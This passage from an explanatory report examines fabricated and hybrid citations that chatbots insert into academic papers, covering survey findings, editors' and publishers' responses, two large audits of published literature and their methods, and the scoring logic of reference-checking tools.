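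None of these accounts quotes the reference, so we can't tell whether it was a hybrid, and none explains why Topaz's checks failed. The checks may have come before the final edits. If an author checks the references and then asks a chatbot to polish the text again, the check doesn't cover the version that goes to the journal. An author who asked only for better grammar also has little reason to look for a new entry in the bibliography.

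Something similar may have happened with the dental paper that cited a nonexistent work by Guillaume Cabanac. One of its authors told Naddaf and Quill that the team had used ChatGPT to find references and verified them all, but that a corrupted one got in by accident during drafting.

### What researchers say they check

*GhostCite* surveyed 97 researchers, mostly in AI and computer security. It excluded three who said both that they often copied references unchecked and that they meticulously verified every field. Of the remaining 94, 30 answered the questions about reviewing.

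| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have you ever copied a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it? | Yes: 39 of 94 | 41.5% |
| Do you check the references when you review a paper? | Only skim them, or don't check: 23 of 30 | 76.7% |
| Have you ever suspected that a submission contained fake references? | No: 24 of 30 | 80.0% |
| Does peer review catch errors in references? | Not very effective, or ineffective: 70 of 94 | 74.5% |

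The first figure includes everyone who has ever done this, even if rarely. Of the 39 who had copied an entry without checking it, 26 said they did so rarely and 13 often. The real numbers may be higher, since people tend to exaggerate how careful they are.

Researchers seem to distrust chatbots more than websites. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 65 said they would always look up a perfect-looking reference that an AI tool gave them. But 61 of 84 respondents usually took a paper's details from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which can return someone else's error. *GhostCite* found 16 papers that cited a real paper, "AugMix", under the same wrong title, and traced the error to the citation button on another website, OpenReview.

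The 24 reviewers who had never suspected a fake were not necessarily careless. They may not have seen one. *GhostCite* found invalid references in about 1% of published papers. If a reviewer had read 20 papers, each with an independent 1% chance of containing one, the chance of encountering none at all would be

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

Submissions probably contain more false references than published papers do, which would make the reviewers' answers less reassuring. The survey had no question about how many papers each person had reviewed.

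When asked what they look for and allowed to choose several options, 28 reviewers chose missing related work, while only about 10 chose whether the cited papers exist. Half of the reviewers rarely or never clicked on a DOI to check. The names of leading researchers will reassure a reviewer who is checking a reference list for omissions, even when those names appear in hybrid references.

Random spot checks would not help much, because nearly nine in ten of the affected papers that *GhostCite* found contained only one invalid reference. Suppose that a paper has 40 references, one of them false, and that each of three reviewers looks up three at random. The chance that at least one of them picks the false reference is

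1 − (37/40)³ ≈ 21%

Checking everything takes far longer. The *GhostCite* team needed 16 people and about a month to verify 2,530 suspicious references by hand.

*GhostCite* also states that participants who used AI inserted invalid references at significantly higher rates than those who did not. None of the 40 survey questions measured this, so the claim has no visible support.

Telling authors to check their references isn't enough either. University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It* describes two chemistry courses in which students wrote essays with chatbots and had to verify every reference. They attended a lecture on false references and learned how to check them in databases. Many spent more than an hour on the task, yet 49% of the final essays still contained fabricated references. Some of these references may have been to real papers but with a wrong year or issue number,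 since the library also uses "fabricated" for single false details.

### How a hybrid passes a quick check

Most readers judge a reference by signs that are easy to check, such as a familiar author, a title that fits the subject or a normal-looking link, rather than searching for every title. Naddaf and Quill analyze a reference that an AI model produced in a 2025 study. It cites a nonexistent paper, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", attributed to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 2022.

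| What a reader might ask | What is true | What would expose the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Do I know the author? | Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers | Schleider's list of publications |
| Do these people work together? | Both co-authors have published with Schleider | The same list |
| Does the title fit? | The authors have used some of the same words in real titles | A search for the exact title |
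| Are the volume and pages plausible? | Volume 18 fits the year 2022, and the page range fits the volume | The volume's table of contents |
| Does the DOI look right? | It starts in the same way as the journal's other DOIs | Opening it, since it leads nowhere |

The answer to every question in the first column is yes, because each question tests one part of the reference and only the combination is false. A reader who knows more about the field may even be easier to reassure, because they recognise Schleider's name and an outsider would not. But a close colleague of Schleider's might know that no such review exists.

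Many people never open the links in a reference, so a DOI with the right prefix is enough to convince them. Others open the link and stop once an article appears, even though GPT-4o's invented references often came with DOIs that led to unrelated papers. Even a dead link may not make people suspicious. In the *GhostCite* survey, 45 of the 75 AI users said that if a chatbot gave them a broken link or DOI, they would assume the paper existed and look for it by hand. Another 24 would assume it was invented, and two would keep the reference and delete the DOI. Looking by hand is sensible, because genuine references also contain broken links, but it only works if the author drops the reference when the search fails.

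Experienced editors can miss fake references even in their own work. In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial on academic freedom with 31 references. At least nine were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references*. One credited John Skrentny, a professor in San Diego, with a paper in the *Journal of Higher Education*, where he had never submitted anything. Another gave the title and journal of a real article by Melanie Baak and colleagues but listed four other people as its authors.

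The editorial also paraphrased Baak's article and attributed the passage to a nonexistent paper by Brendan Cantwell, who studies higher education at Michigan State University. A reader who judged the passage by its content would have found it sound, because it came from a real article.

### The Moses illusion

People also miss false details even when they know the correct ones. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson described this mistake, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. A common explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a question with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure, so the match is close. In 1990 Herre van Oostendorp and Sjaak de Mul found that people noticed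 the error more often when the question named Adam, who has less in common with Noah.

In 2008, Hyunjin Song and Norbert Schwarz gave students the Moses question in either an easy-to-read or a hard-to-read font. They warned the students beforehand that some questions might have no correct answer if taken literally, and asked them to write "can't say" for those. Even so, 88% of the students who saw the easy font answered "two", compared with 53% of those who saw the hard one.

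The sample was small, and the effect of the font may not be reliable. When Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues pooled 17 experiments in 2015, they found that hard-to-read fonts did not help people solve trick maths problems. The illusion itself is better established, and it still occurred in the small experiment despite an explicit warning. This fits the experience of the chemistry students, who also knew to look for errors.

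The same explanation may apply to missed references, but this is an inference, because these experiments used trivia questions and nobody tested reference lists. A real name, a fitting subject and a real journal might match well enough for a reader to accept the whole entry. The neat formatting that models produce could have the same effect as the easy font.

The two tasks also differ in what people already know. Someone who misses the error about Moses knows the right answer, but a reader who sees the Schleider reference usually knows nothing that contradicts it, because few people know everything a researcher has written. Missing the error in the reference may therefore reflect ordinary ignorance rather than an illusion. The comparison works better for corrupted references to famous papers. An AI researcher who overlooks the wrong authors on a well-known paper, such as "DeepFM" in the NeurIPS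 table, makes much the same mistake as someone who misses the error about Moses.

### Are hybrids harder to catch than complete inventions?

If partial matching applies to references, readers should miss hybrids more often than wholly fabricated references, just as they miss Moses more often than Adam. No one seems to have tested this. A good experiment would give reviewers the same manuscript with one false reference in the same place, randomly chosen to be either a hybrid or a complete invention. The manuscript would also need some genuine but obscure references, because otherwise a reviewer who doubted everything unfamiliar would appear to be good at spotting false ones.

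Counts of published references can't replace such an experiment. Of the 100 false references from NeurIPS, only two had nothing real in them, which might suggest that reviewers catch complete inventions and let hybrids through. But the number published depends on two things:

number published = number submitted × share that reviewers and editors miss

Suppose a group of journals has published 90 hybrids and 10 wholly fabricated references. The table shows three hypothetical histories that would each lead to those totals.

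| Hybrids submitted | Wholly fabricated references submitted | Hybrids missed | Wholly fabricated references missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 300 | 500 | 30% | 2% |
| 1,800 | 20 | 5% | 50% |

In the first row, the two kinds are equally hard to catch. Hybrids are 15 times as likely to get through in the second row and a tenth as likely in the third. The third row is plausible because Walters and Wilder found that language models seldom invent a journal. Reviewers who were equally good at spotting both kinds would still let through far more hybrids.

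The available figures for submissions don't separate the two kinds of reference. Grounded AI, a company that sells a reference checker, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in published work. If the manuscripts are comparable, publishers catch most of the problematic references. To fill in the table, the company would have to sort the flagged references in both groups by which parts are real.

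A hybrid reference probably attracts less suspicion than a wholly invented one from a reader who skims the list, but it is easier to disprove once someone suspects it. *JAMA Pediatrics* has complete tables of contents, so Tuquero could show that the Keyes paper was missing from the issue cited. A reference to an unknown author in an unknown journal may be invented, or genuine but poorly indexed. When *Nature*'s reporters checked 100 suspicious publications by hand, they could not reach a verdict on 13, some of which cited articles in regional journals in languages other than English.

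### A real name belongs to somebody

Unlike complete inventions, hybrids name real people who can object to them. In early 2026, a professor who taught a course on e-learning asked Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a copy of their supposed 2023 paper "Instructional presence and learner success in synchronous and asynchronous eLearning". The two often work together but had not written it, as Information for Practice's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* (2026) recounts. The reference named a real journal but had a false DOI, according to Briefly's *Journal Submissions Riddled With AI-Created Fake Citations*.

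The professor taught the subject and evidently believed the paper existed. The mistake came to light only because the request went to two people who knew they had not written the paper.

Hodges also received a book proposal to review and found that it cited a nonexistent Springer book, supposedly edited by Hodges and Moore. Because the reference used Hodges's real name, Hodges could recognize it as false before publication. This may happen fairly often, since editors tend to look for reviewers among the researchers a manuscript cites.

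But most people have no routine way of finding out that a false reference names them. Cabanac found out only because Google Scholar treated the false reference as a real preprint, and Keyes heard from NOTUS. Sarah Richardson heard from the editor in chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly*, who wrote to researchers about false references to their work. Retraction Watch, a site that reports on withdrawn papers, treats this effort as unusual in *Above and beyond* (2026). Its *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025) reports that a paper even cited Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of the site, for an article Oransky did not write.

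NOTUS obtained denials for three of the nonexistent papers cited in the MAHA report. Two came from Keyes and the paediatrician Harold Farber, and a university spokesperson gave the third on behalf of the psychiatrist Robert Findling. A fourth paper was credited to "Shah, M. B.", but NOTUS could not find an ADHD researcher of that name. Nobody could disown the paper, but the reporters found that it was missing from the table of contents of *Pediatrics*, the journal it named. All four references named real journals, and checking those journals was enough to expose them, although the denials made the finding harder to dismiss.

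### What editors do now

Some editors have begun to look for false references before they send a manuscript to reviewers. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that the journal rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of false references. Johnston checks references with iThenticate, a plagiarism detector. A reference to a genuine work should match entries in published bibliographies, because other papers have usually cited the work in nearly the same words. Johnston looks up references that match only partly or in an unusual way. The method presumably works less well for genuine works that few people have cited, and for ghost references that many have copied.

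Larger publishers are automating the first step of checking references. Frontiers built a tool that flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some turn out to be fine. The physics publisher IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's checker to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. For the 2026 ICLR conference, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. The organisers rejected those with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many there were.

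Publishers also differ over what to do with the manuscript.

| Publisher or journal | Response to a false reference in a submission |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and bars the authors from resubmitting it |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns the paper to its author, but usually rejects it if there are more than a few or they affect the whole work |
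| Sage | Rejects the paper, or asks for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor problems |

The *Review of International Political Economy* belongs to Taylor & Francis, so an editor can be stricter than the publisher. The *Journal of Science Communication* (JCOM) has a similar policy. It requires authors to disclose their use of generative AI and commits to rejecting, withdrawing or retracting a manuscript with fabricated content at any stage.

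There is less agreement about papers that are already published. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a commentary in which two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue for retracting any paper with a hallucinated reference. They say that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that the threat of retraction might make them check more carefully.

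David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on whether the reference supports the study's results. Topaz, who has since led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, agrees and would correct a paper with one or two incidental false references. Resnik's approach seems fairer to authors who made a mistake like Topaz's own, but it means more work for editors, who have to determine how each reference was used in the argument.

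The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat a false reference as misconduct, because misconduct implies intent, and PLOS leaves the question of intent to the author's institution. A reference alone rarely shows whether an error was deliberate, and the authors' explanations can matter a great deal. Springer Nature has corrected papers instead of retracting them when the authors could document how the error arose, for instance through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the work was reliable.

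The *International Dental Journal* corrected its paper in March 2026 to cite Cabanac's real preprint. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted the editorial on academic freedom that November, after its authors could not explain how the false references got into it.

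## Two audits of the published literature

In May 2026, two groups released audits of references that had got past moderators, reviewers and editors. Each audit covered about 2.5 million papers. Topaz, whose own false reference had prompted the work, published a letter in *The Lancet* on 7 May, and Zhao and colleagues posted a preprint the next day. Topaz's group counted 4,046 false references in three years of medical papers, while Zhao's group estimated 146,932 across four archives in 2025 alone. Much of the difference comes from how each group searched.

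### Searching for 111 million titles

Zhao and colleagues collected references from papers dated 2020 to 2025 and tested whether each cited title exists. They did this in four steps.

1. They set aside the 18.2% of references that had no title.
2. They looked up each remaining title in a combined index of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and compared it with the 20 most similar records.
3. For titles without a match, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the entry was meant to cite an academic work. They dropped news articles, technical reports and policy documents, corrected titles that software had extracted wrongly, and searched again.
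4. They searched Google Scholar for whatever was left.

The first search left 4.9% of references unmatched. The third step cut this to 2.33% and then to 1.54%, which is still more than a million references. Google Scholar searches removed some of those from the unmatched set.

A title matched a record if the two titles differed by at most three single-character edits. It also matched if the longer title began or ended with the whole of the shorter one, provided the shorter one had at least ten letters or digits. Finally, it matched if the number of characters inserted and deleted to turn one title into the other was at most a tenth of their combined length. For two titles of 60 characters each, this last rule allows a total of 12 insertions and deletions, or about six replaced letters.

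The second rule accepts references that omit a subtitle, but it also accepts some invented titles. "Deep learning", the 2015 article in *Nature*, has 12 letters, so an invented title ending in "with deep learning" would match it if the search returned that record. The false Self-Refine reference, which adds "with GPT-4" to a real title, would probably pass too. Zhao and colleagues chose lenient rules because they preferred undercounting false references to overcounting them. They report similar trends with other thresholds.

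### Why they count only the excess

Many unmatched references are to real works. Some cite journals in other languages under a translated title, and others cite works that no database covers. References like these went unmatched at a fairly steady rate before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as the search's normal error and count only the rise above it. Their regression is

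U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, α is a constant, and γᵥ adjusts for the venue cited. The term of interest is εₜ, the change in the probability that a reference is unmatched in month t compared with November 2022.

Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 1.4% in some later month, with the same mix of venues. Then εₜ is 0.4%. If papers from the later month contain a million references, 14,000 have no match, and an estimated 4,000 of those are false. The venue term matters because authors might start citing more journals that the databases cover badly, which would raise the unmatched share even if nobody invented a reference.

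This method can't identify which 4,000 of the 14,000 are false. It also assumes that the normal error stays the same, which may not be true. Databases have had years to add the works cited in 2020, but they may not have added the months-old works cited in a paper from late 2025. The formula doesn't account for the age of the cited work. Google Scholar lists new papers quickly, so it probably includes most of these recent works, but any it lacks would inflate the figures for the last few months.

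Zhao and colleagues also excluded references to venues that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023, mainly to remove obscure foreign-language journals. This lowers their estimate because it removes any reference with an invented journal. The estimate therefore covers hybrids with a real venue much better than wholly fabricated references. The effect is probably small for articles, since Walters and Wilder found that ChatGPT seldom invented a journal.

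### Rates by archive

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, set the two audits side by side and list Zhao's estimated rates for 2025.

| Archive | Contents | References collected, 2020–2025 | Estimated false references, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
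| SSRN | Manuscripts in social science and law | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published medical and biological papers | 19.2 million, from a random tenth of the papers | 0.27% |

The rate for SSRN is about one reference in 52. The total of 146,932 is partly an estimate, because the data did not cover the whole year. Zhao and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts to estimate the last months of 2025, when the numbers were highest.

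The rise in false references began in earnest in mid-2024 and was steeper where authors seem to use language models more. Across arXiv subfields, the estimated rate of false references correlated at 0.44 with the estimated use of language models in writing. Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references, so a small number of manuscripts with many false references can't account for the increase.

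### Who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the names on these references belong to real researchers. They took names with a full first name and surname, dropped any middle names, and searched Semantic Scholar for papers by anyone with that name. They kept only papers close in subject to the one containing the reference. A match therefore means that someone with that name has written on a similar topic.

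They could not sort the unmatched references into false ones and search errors, so they gave each one a probability of being false:

pₜ = εₜ / (εₜ + u₀)

Here u₀ is the unmatched rate in the third quarter of 2022. If u₀ is 1% and the rate in another period is 0.5 percentage points higher, each unmatched reference from that other period has an estimated one-third probability of being false. A regression on these probabilities estimates how false references differ from others on average.

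| Finding | Group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Names are 22.2% less likely to match a real author | Names on references to titles that do not exist | Names on references whose titles matched a record, in the same field and period |
| Authors have published more, have more citations and more often have male names | Names in the first group that did match an author | Names on the matched references that also matched an author |
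| Citing authors had published less before 2023 | Authors of papers with at least one unmatched reference, adjusted for search errors | Authors of papers with none, drawn at random from the same month and research area |

The 22.2% figure suggests that hybrids are common. For example, if nine in ten names on real references matched an author, about seven in ten names on false references would too. But some of those matches are coincidences, because a very common name written by a model will often belong to someone in the field. The sample also excludes names whose first names appear only as initials, the format most medical journals use in reference lists.

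The second finding fits the recall experiments, since prominent people appear more often in training text, but part of it may come from the matching method. Anyone who wrote a real cited paper has at least that one paper on the topic, so even someone who has published very little can match. A name on an invented title matches only if that person has written something else on a related topic, which favours people with long publication lists.

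The real references in the same papers also lean towards prominent and male authors, so the bias isn't limited to invented titles. It could come from chatbots suggesting famous people's work, real or invented, or from the citing habits of the researchers who use them.

### False references that a title search passes

A title search doesn't detect false authors attached to a real title. Denny and colleagues found a reference that gave the correct title and conference for a 2023 paper but named four people who did not write it and cited a page on which no paper starts. Zhao's program would accept this reference because it checks only the title.

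Zhao and colleagues expect false references with real titles to be few compared with those with invented titles. The tests of models give little support for that, since corrupted references far outnumbered invented papers in Niimi's test of GPT-4.1. If 17 in every 30 false references had real titles, as in the computing education study, the total for 2025 would be about 340,000 instead of 147,000. That figure is too high, because the study's search favoured references with real titles, but leaving them out is still a substantial omission.

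The other gap is in the Google Scholar step. Zhao and colleagues accept a title if Google Scholar lists the paper itself, if it has a "[CITATION]" entry with at least three citations, or if the exact title appears in at least three records. They chose three so that a false reference would not be accepted because of the one paper that contains it. But a ghost reference passes once enough papers have repeated it, so the rule will miss more ghost references as their citations accumulate. Tay's example, the nonexistent work by Williamson and Piattoeva, had 43 citations and would have passed as genuine.

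### Starting from the identifier

Topaz and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, starting with papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier.

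CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure. A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two did not match, the reference went through a series of filters, then a search of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The group called it fabricated only if its title was in none of them. A real paper with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error, so this audit, like Zhao's, misses references that give real titles false authors.

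| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose faster, from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Of the 2,810 affected papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references and 246 had three or more.

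The worst example was a 2025 cancer-journal paper on ways of joining the ureters to the bowel after bladder surgery. Of its 30 checked references, 18 were fabricated. All 18 were hybrids that named real urologists, fit the paper's narrow subject and were dated 2023 or 2024.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers and other articles had 10.6. Topaz gave 林 two reasons: reviews have longer reference lists, and their authors are especially likely to use AI. Because the figures are rates per paper, they don't show how much each reason contributes. If reviews cite 57% more works than other articles, their longer reference lists alone would explain the whole difference.

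Topaz's group doesn't claim that a language model wrote every one of these references. The timing suggests that models played a part, since medical papers take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication and the sharpest rise in fabricated references began in mid-2024. But two people were core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on topics as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria. This suggests a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts. A paper mill may well use a chatbot, but the false references are then part of a larger fraud rather than one author's mistake.

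Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 with a correction, a retraction or some other response. Many of the papers were only months old, so publishers hadn't had long to act, but most publishers probably didn't know there was anything to correct. Other papers already cite some of the fabricated works.

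Neither audit covers papers written with today's models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) gave the prompts from Walters and Wilder's 2023 test to newer models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They found that the newer models rarely invented references, though some still did. The rate of invented references in published papers might therefore start to fall, but it had not by February 2026. Papers already in journals will keep their invented references unless somebody corrects them.

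### The problem of false alarms

Topaz told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. Suppose that a checker wrongly flags only one genuine reference in a thousand. Nearly all of the 97.1 million references are genuine, so it would produce about

97,100,000 × 0.001 = 97,100

false alarms, or 24 for every fabricated reference that the group reported. Even if such a checker also caught every real fabrication in that total, fewer than one flag in twenty would be correct.

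The group used filters to prevent this, including one that used a language model to separate fabricated titles from harmless variations, such as abbreviations. When people reviewed the results, they found that 91% of the references labelled as fabricated really were. If this rate applies to all 4,046 references with that label, about 364 are genuine works, and the system wrongly labelled only about one reference in 267,000.

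For comparison, Badalova and Mayr tested five public reference checkers on a set that included 71 genuine references. Even the checker with the fewest false alarms flagged 20 of them.

The first version of İlter's audit of survey preprints, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of citations could not be traced to any publication. Errors in extracting the references from PDF files inflated this figure. Extraction often drops spaces, so in many entries the DOI ran into the next word. The program then looked up a DOI that did not exist and recorded it as invented. Some of the "references" were fragments of tables.

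For the corrected version, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files and got a rate of 0.14%, less than a hundredth of the original figure. The program had originally flagged 939 citations, none of which turned out to be fabricated, and had missed all 13 references that İlter now considers false. Nine of those 13 were in the 16 papers, out of 50, from which the program had extracted nothing.

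Zhao's group subtracts false alarms from its count rather than filtering them out. This takes less effort and works well for measuring a trend, but it doesn't produce a list of papers that an editor could act on, which Topaz's group can provide.

### Two very different rates

Both audits cover PubMed Central, so their results for 2025 should be roughly comparable. The papers in Zhao's sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% would mean some 1,400 false references per 10,000 papers. This estimate is somewhat high because the rate leaves out references without titles. Topaz's group found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of the year, which is lower by a factor of more than twenty.

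The identifiers probably explain much of this. PubMed does not issue a number for a paper that doesn't exist, so an invented reference has one only if an author, a chatbot or a publisher's software attached a number that belongs to something else or to nothing. Most invented references presumably have no PubMed identifier, so they are among the 28.5 million references that the group did not check. Practical Neurology lists this as a limitation of the audit and adds that the group measured precision but not recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system finds. The *Lancet* figures are therefore best read as a minimum.

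Zhao's figures may be too high. The 0.39% for arXiv is nearly three times the 0.14% that İlter found by reading the doubtful entries in 50 arXiv surveys of language models, and it lies outside İlter's margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%. But that margin is too narrow, because most of the false references came from two papers, and one more such paper would have raised the rate considerably. Surveys of language models also aren't typical of arXiv. Both audits show a rise since 2024 despite their different methods, and that rise is much better established than the rate of false references itself.

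### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv has moderators who decide whether a submission is suitable, though they do not carry out peer review. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025, and compared them with the papers it had accepted. They estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation.

The other 21.2% were in the rejected submissions, which held only about a million references, compared with 44 million in the accepted papers, which covered a longer period. Rejected submissions therefore had a much higher rate of false references. Moderators could have produced this result without checking any references, since careless manuscripts usually have other faults. Tay notes that arXiv now targets fabricated references directly, but these figures predate that change.

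To see how many false references journals remove, the group compared bioRxiv preprints with their published versions. Of 261,928 preprints, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of those had been published, and the group could check 2,241 of them in PubMed Central. After adjusting for search errors, the group estimates that 85.3% of the false references remained in the published versions.

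This measures how well journals remove false references from the papers they accept. It leaves out preprints that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references, so it can't show how many false references peer review keeps out of print. Grounded AI's comparison of submissions with published work suggests that journals keep out more false references by rejecting papers than by correcting them.

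More selective journals did not do much better. Rates were clearly lower at the highest-impact journals and clearly higher at the lowest-impact ones, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend. Checking references specifically does find invented ones, even late in the process. According to Badalova and Mayr, ACL 2026 checked the references in the final versions of papers it had already accepted and found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 papers.

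## Checking a reference field by field

The two audit teams tested millions of references and could accept some wrong verdicts. An editor about to question an author over a single reference needs a slower check that compares the whole entry with the record of one work.

### The procedure

1. Split the reference into its fields, if possible from the author's source file rather than a PDF.
2. Open the identifier and compare the title and authors there with those in the reference.
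3. If that doesn't confirm the reference, search at least two databases for the title.
4. If the title leads nowhere, search for the authors and the year.
5. Take the record that fits best and compare every field with it.
6. Classify the reference, and look into anything doubtful by hand.

Title matching should allow some variation, but not too much. In *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, Misra and Udandarao (2026) checked about 200 references from three models. Looking up the exact title and first author caught about 65% of the invented references. Approximate matching caught about 75%, but similar titles caused some false positives.

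İlter's program requires a cited title to be at least 85% similar to the one on record. For arXiv papers it also tries the title of the first version, because authors sometimes rename a paper. Titles of papers on different subjects can still pass this test. "Learning to classify images" and "Learning to classify graphs" differ in four of their 27 characters, which makes them 85.2% similar. The program therefore also requires each longer word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

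The search by author and year is most useful for hybrids, because searching for their titles doesn't find the real paper. One of the survey preprints that İlter audited credits Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen with a 2022 article in the journal *Patterns* called "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases". No such paper exists. But in 2022 Schramowski, Cigdem Turan, Nico Andersen and two others published a paper on human-like biases in language models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and a search for "Schramowski 2022" would probably find it. İlter's program didn't search by author and year, and for five of the nine mixtures in the audit, it didn't find the real work behind the reference.

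An author search helps less when the names are invented too. Another of the nine mixtures lists its authors as Zhang, Chen and Zhao, three very common surnames.

### Why every field can pass

The "DeepFM" reference from NeurIPS combines the title of one paper with the authors, conference and year of another, by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. A checker that looked up each field separately would find nothing wrong. To find the error, it has to compare all the fields with a single record, either the one for "DeepFM" or the one for Kingma and Ba's paper.

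Comparing two fields works better than comparing one, but it still misses some fabricated references. İlter's second round of checks compared the surnames of the first three authors. In the *Patterns* reference, all three surnames are right and only the first names are wrong. The author comparison picked out 67 references with a familiar title and the wrong authors, but only four were fabricated, and only two of those were among the nine mixtures. Two other mixtures carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so looking up the number seemed to confirm them.

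A checker also has to ignore harmless differences. *CiteAnchor* (2026), another checking system, instructs a language model not to count shortened author lists, initials, abbreviated venues, different editions of a book, or a preprint cited in place of the published version as errors. If the record describes a different work, the model must not use it to judge the reference.

The final classification depends on what the searches found.

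| Result | Classification |
|---|---|
| One record agrees in every field, apart from harmless differences | Genuine |
| A record has the same title but clearly different authors, venue or year | Corrupted |
| No record has the title, but the authors, venue or identifier are real | A hybrid, or a real paper missing from the databases |
| Nothing matches, and every search worked | An invention, or a real work missing from the databases |
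| A search failed | Not checked |

Some tools omit the last category. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) searches Semantic Scholar, which limits how many requests it answers, and labels any reference that scores below 60 out of 100 "likely hallucinated". If an overloaded server returns nothing, the reference scores zero and gets that label, though it could pass an hour later.

### The SourceVerify score

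Many checkers reduce the comparison to one number. SourceVerify, the service that Smith and colleagues used to test 38 models, gives each field a verdict and calculates a weighted average:

authenticity = max(0, Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

The weights w are 0.25 each for the title and the identifier, 0.20 for the authors, and 0.15 each for the year and the venue. The verdict v is +1 for a match, 0.75 for an abbreviated match, 0.5 for a partial match, 0 for a field the service can't confirm, and −1 for a contradiction. Both sums omit any field missing from the reference.

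Suppose that a reference has the right authors, venue and year for a real paper but a different title, and no identifier. This is how "DeepFM" would look beside the record of Kingma and Ba's paper. Its score is

(−0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33

Now take a reference to a real paper with the right title and venue but the wrong authors and year, again without an identifier:

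(0.25 − 0.20 − 0.15 + 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.05 / 0.75 ≈ 0.07

The real paper scores 0.07 and the invented one scores 0.33, so any threshold low enough to accept the real paper also accepts the invented one. The score measures how much of an entry agrees with a record, and a reference with an invented title may agree in everything else.

| Reference | Identifier | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Invented title, contradicted; authors, venue and year right | None | 0.33 |
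| Invented title, unconfirmed; authors, venue and year right | None | 0.67 |
| Invented title, contradicted; authors, venue and year right | Contradicted | 0 |
| Real title and venue; authors and year wrong | None | 0.07 |
| Real title and venue; authors and year wrong | Correct | 0.30 |

The verdict on the title changes the score most. If the service can't confirm an invented title but finds nothing to contradict it, the score doubles from 0.33 to 0.67. A genuine paper missing from the databases would also score 0.67 if its authors, venue and year were confirmed. Under Smith and colleagues' formula, an unconfirmed field lowers the score because its weight stays in the denominator, although they write that it does not.

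The choice between marking a title contradicted and marking it unconfirmed can be somewhat arbitrary. If nobody wrote a paper with the cited title, every record a search returns is for some other work. A checker that compares the reference with the nearest record will find a contradiction, while one that follows *CiteAnchor*'s rule will discard the record and leave the title unconfirmed. The reference to Neel Nanda's supposed 2023 article, which had only an author, a year and a title, would score 0.17 with a contradicted title and 0.58 with an unconfirmed one.

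A false reference can also score higher without an identifier. The reference in the third row scores 0 with an identifier that belongs to another work and 0.33 with none.

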